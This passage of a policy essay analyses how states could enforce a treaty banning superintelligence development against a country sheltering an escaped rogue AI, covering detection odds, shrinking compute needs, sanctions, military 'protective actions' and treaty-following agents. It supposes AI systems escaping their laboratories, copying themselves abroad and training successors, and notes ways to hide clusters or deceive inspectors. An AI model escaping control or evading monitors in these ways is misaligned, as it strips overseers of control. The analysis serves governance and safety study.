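A two-in-three chance of exposure might deter X at the start. If X went ahead anyway, that chance would be much less useful to other governments, because by the third year the AI might have trained a successor or placed copies in other countries. The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because a cluster 64 times larger would be easier to find unless X had spread it over many sites.

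Better intelligence could raise the yearly chance of detection. The draft allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If X has 67 suspicious buildings and inspectors choose among them at random, 20 inspections give them the 30% chance assumed here. If a defector's information cuts the list to 33 buildings, the chance rises to about 60% a year, or 94% over three years.

### What happens when AI needs less compute

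Hardware checks work only if a dangerous AI needs a lot of hardware. On 4 December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had needed fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. According to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, that was far less than outsiders had assumed, because better algorithms had contributed more than extra computing power.

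A training run of 10²⁶ operations is still 100 times the draft treaty's limit, but the draft's figures imply that a fairly small cluster could do it. If 16 H100s need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, about 3,200 could perform 10²⁶ in one year. They would draw around 3 megawatts, well below the level that satellites can reliably detect. X would also need to know how to train such a model, but an AI that had escaped from a leading laboratory might be able to explain it.

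The number of chips needed is also falling, though researchers disagree about how fast. Scher and colleagues used an older estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the fall at about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a yearly fall of 16-fold to 60-fold, based on models from 2023 to 2025. The table applies these rates to the 3,200 chips. The draft would let anyone keep at most 16 chips without monitoring.

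| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after one year | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | about 1,070 | 4.8 |
| 6-fold | about 530 | 3.0 |
| 16-fold | 200 | 1.9 |
| 60-fold | about 50 | 1.3 |

Extrapolating the faster rates very far would be unreliable, since 16 chips might not have enough memory to train such a model however good the algorithms became. The rates also come from a period when thousands of researchers were free to publish and compete. The draft would ban much of that research to slow the fall, but a rogue AI could continue its own research.

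On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most treaty proposals that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's statement covered most of its models but not necessarily the strongest, which may have needed more compute. If only the strongest models are dangerous enough to matter, inspectors have more time than the table suggests.

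Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small sites look like ordinary buildings and there are so many of them. Tracking chips from the factory should keep working longer. If governments started tracking before a crisis, inspectors would have to search only for chips made before tracking began, but if governments waited, there might be millions of untracked modern chips to find.

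Kaplan's own proposal relies less on hardware. Companies would measure what their finished models can do, whether the models can evade safety monitors, and how much they speed up AI research, and there would be outside auditors inside the laboratories. That could reduce the chance of an escape, but it would not help much in finding an AI that X had already hidden, because X would have to let the auditors in.

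### What members could offer or withhold

Inspectors may miss a hidden AI, so a state also needs to be better off without one. MIRI proposes giving members access to the coalition's computing clusters for socially useful work, and having richer members help poorer ones with technical support and the cost of monitoring. Members could deny chips to countries that stay out and refuse to import their AI services. Tougher measures would include broader trade sanctions and visa bans.

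A government that expected an invasion would care more about a security guarantee than about access to good AI, which would not protect it. In the 1970s the United States persuaded South Korea to abandon a secret nuclear weapons programme, partly by warning that their alliance was at risk. A guarantee without forces behind it is less convincing. In 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

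The earlier example of a state deciding whether to help a rogue AI can show how these measures compare. A state that helps gains 10 if the AI keeps its word and loses 100 if it doesn't. A state that refuses loses nothing if it is secure and 50 if it is desperate. If *p* is the chance that the AI keeps its word, a guaranteed penalty of 20 for helping lowers the expected result of helping from 110*p* − 100 to 110*p* − 120. The secure state now never helps, because it would lose 10 even if the AI were certain to keep its word. The desperate state helps only if *p* is above 70/110, or 64%, compared with 45% without the penalty.

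The desperate state loses 50 if it refuses. A guarantee that cut this loss to 30 would raise the threshold exactly as much as the penalty does. The right-hand column shows what happens when the state expects to face the penalty only if inspectors find the cluster within three years.

| State | Lowest *p* at which it helps, with no penalty | With a certain penalty of 20 | With a 66% chance of the penalty |
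|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | 91% | never helps | never helps |
| Desperate, with a guarantee | 64% | 82% | 76% |
| Desperate, without a guarantee | 45% | 64% | 57% |

To stop the desperate state from helping however much it trusted the AI, members would need a penalty of at least 60 that was sure to be imposed, or a penalty of 20 and a guarantee worth another 40. Access to lawful AI would do little to deter it. If that access halved what the rogue AI could add, from 10 to 5, the threshold without a penalty would rise only from 45% to 48%. The figures are invented, but they suggest that members should find out what a government fears before deciding what to offer it.

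The calculation treats the penalty as separate from the loss from refusing, but in practice they may affect each other. Sanctions that ruined X's economy or cut X off from its allies could leave X with the rogue AI as its only source of money and protection. MIRI cites the crippling sanctions on North Korea as an example of how other countries can respond to a state that seeks dangerous technology, but North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons.

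A penalty also has to end if X gives up the AI. Suppose members impose the full 20 and say that 15 will stay in place whatever X does. Giving up the AI then reduces X's penalty by only 5. Amnesty would give X more reason to give it up, and X's officials might care most about a promise not to prosecute them.

Members could limit the pardon to states that confess before an inspection, cut the AI's power within days, hand over its records and help find other copies. Otherwise, X could keep helping the AI until inspectors found it and still be pardoned. X could still owe compensation for past attacks. The offer should also become less generous over time, so that X's ministers have a reason to accept it this month instead of next year.

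### Protective actions

If X rejected the offer, other members could go further under the draft by Scher and colleagues. Article XII permits "protective actions" when there is credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the agreement, is developing or deploying superintelligence in breach of its rules, or is about to. A member could sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips, or use military force to disable or destroy its hardware.

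The article tries to keep such attacks limited:

- Except in an emergency, members must first try measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council.
- The action must be necessary and proportionate, and those carrying it out must limit harm to civilians where practical.
- They may not use it to take territory, overthrow a government or seize resources.
- They must state publicly what they are attacking, why, and what would make them stop, though they can delay the statement for security reasons.
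- They must stop once the danger has passed, and the agreement's council then reviews what they did.

Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules. Before any such action, a member with a complaint can demand an explanation from the accused state, which has five days to provide one.

The article might not apply to X, because it is aimed at superintelligence, like the rest of the draft. That defence would be weaker if the AI were training a successor. The draft presumes that any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so the attacker would not have to prove what X intended. The presumption also means that a hidden cluster training a fairly modest model could become a military target.

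Critics could fairly object that the article might cause the war it is meant to prevent. X would know its data centres were possible targets, so it would have reason to bury them, spread them out and put its forces on alert. Its rivals might then treat those precautions as evidence of guilt. The promise not to retaliate binds only members, and even a member might break it if its data centre had just been blown up.

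The safeguards against unjustified attacks are also weak. A single state can judge the evidence credible and attack before the council has looked at it. Because the council needs both the United States and China to agree, either could then block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

Scher and colleagues answer that governments frightened of superintelligence would attack anyway, and that written rules would deter violators and make abuse less likely. This is a reasonable argument for having some rules but a weaker one for authorising force in advance, because a treaty could set out the same limits without promising that other members will accept an attack.

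Their historical examples are the Stuxnet worm, the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. These do not settle the question. None led immediately to an invasion, but the dispute over Iraq's weapons was part of the case for the 2003 war, and neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

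### States that stay outside

A state that never joined the ban would break no promise by helping a rogue AI. Members could still control their own companies and citizens. MIRI's plan would ban them from assisting forbidden research even when they are abroad, and a ban on aid could likewise cover an engineer who moved to X to maintain the AI's servers. Members would also have to watch one another, because one of them might hide its own project in a non-member's territory.

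The plan depends heavily on which states stay out, because one that makes its own chips, such as China, could keep supplying X. MIRI therefore puts most effort into persuading countries that already have many advanced chips to join. Nearly all of these countries depend on trade with the United States, China or both.

Members also need to keep some penalties in reserve. If they had already cut off an outsider's chips, trade and bank accounts because it refused to sign, they would have little left to threaten when a rogue AI approached it. They would do better to restrict chips for staying out and save broader sanctions for helping an AI. They should also reward an outsider that secretly turned the AI away and reported the approach, perhaps with monitored computing time or help with its defences, even if it still refused to join.

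Some groups outside the ban are not governments. In a discussion of MIRI's plan, one reader asked what would stop a Latin American drug cartel from pursuing superintelligence with leftover chips. Scher compared the problem to keeping other dangerous weapons from such groups, and expected governments to crack down on smuggling and recruitment. A cartel that sheltered a rogue AI would be easier to raid than a state, unless the local government protected the cartel.

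### A violator with nuclear weapons

The ban would be hardest to enforce against a country with nuclear weapons. Scher imagines a coalition threatening to destroy other countries' AI infrastructure if necessary, even if those countries would see this as a reason for "military retaliation". Whether a coalition should carry out that threat against a nuclear-armed state depends on how much an attack would achieve.

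Suppose there is a 20% chance that the rogue AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war. Bombing its data centres would halve this to 10% but carry a 5% chance of starting a nuclear war, so the total risk would fall to about 15%. If the AI had copies elsewhere and the bombing only cut the risk from the AI to 17%, the total would rise to about 21%, and the attack would make everyone less safe despite weakening the AI.

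Governments that could not safely bomb the violator's territory could still stop its chip imports, disconnect suspicious networks, hunt for the AI's copies in other countries and strengthen their own defences. They could also privately offer its ruler a guarantee, since nuclear weapons do not protect a ruler from a coup or an economic collapse. These measures might contain the AI for some time but could not ensure that it was gone.

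The draft's procedures would largely fail if the violator were the United States or China, because either country could veto a challenge inspection of itself. The other would still have its own intelligence agencies and a right to all the information the agreement's technical staff collected. It could publish what it knew and threaten to resume its own AI programme, which might pressure the violator but could also restart the race.

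### Agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government's promises would be easier to trust if its own AI agents refused to help it break them. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes building agents that obey their government except when an order would violate a particular treaty. The treaty's text would guide the agents, much as some AI companies already train their models to follow a written constitution. Inspections by other governments might then be less intrusive, because inspectors could check the agents instead of watching everything the government did with them.

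Suppose X had joined the ban and used such agents to run its power grid, buy equipment and manage its cloud services. If an official told the agents to supply electricity to a known rogue AI, they would refuse. The official could still order a technician to do it by hand, but more people would have to know. Country Y could use similar agents to check exports, which would make it harder for one corrupt minister to send chips to X.

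The agents could refuse an order only if they recognised it as a breach. If X told them the data centre belonged to a hospital company, they might keep the power on. X could also show foreign inspectors one version of an agent and use another, or replace the agent with a model that followed orders. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes secure hardware that could help prove which model was running, but warns that existing chips may not withstand tampering by a well-funded state.

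Building the agents may also get harder as AI improves. According to the same report, a few years of work could probably make current systems refuse to violate international agreements, but doing this with much more capable systems might be extremely difficult. A government that relied on an AI to obey a treaty would be relying on its training having worked, as it would when relying on the AI to obey anything else.

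The proposal would not bind a rogue AI. It covers agents that states deploy, and it assumes that someone has built each agent to respect the treaty and can keep it that way. Nobody could add such a rule to an AI that had already escaped without first regaining control of it. If its makers had trained it to follow a treaty before it escaped, that training might still restrain it, but an AI that had stopped obeying its makers might have stopped obeying the treaty too.
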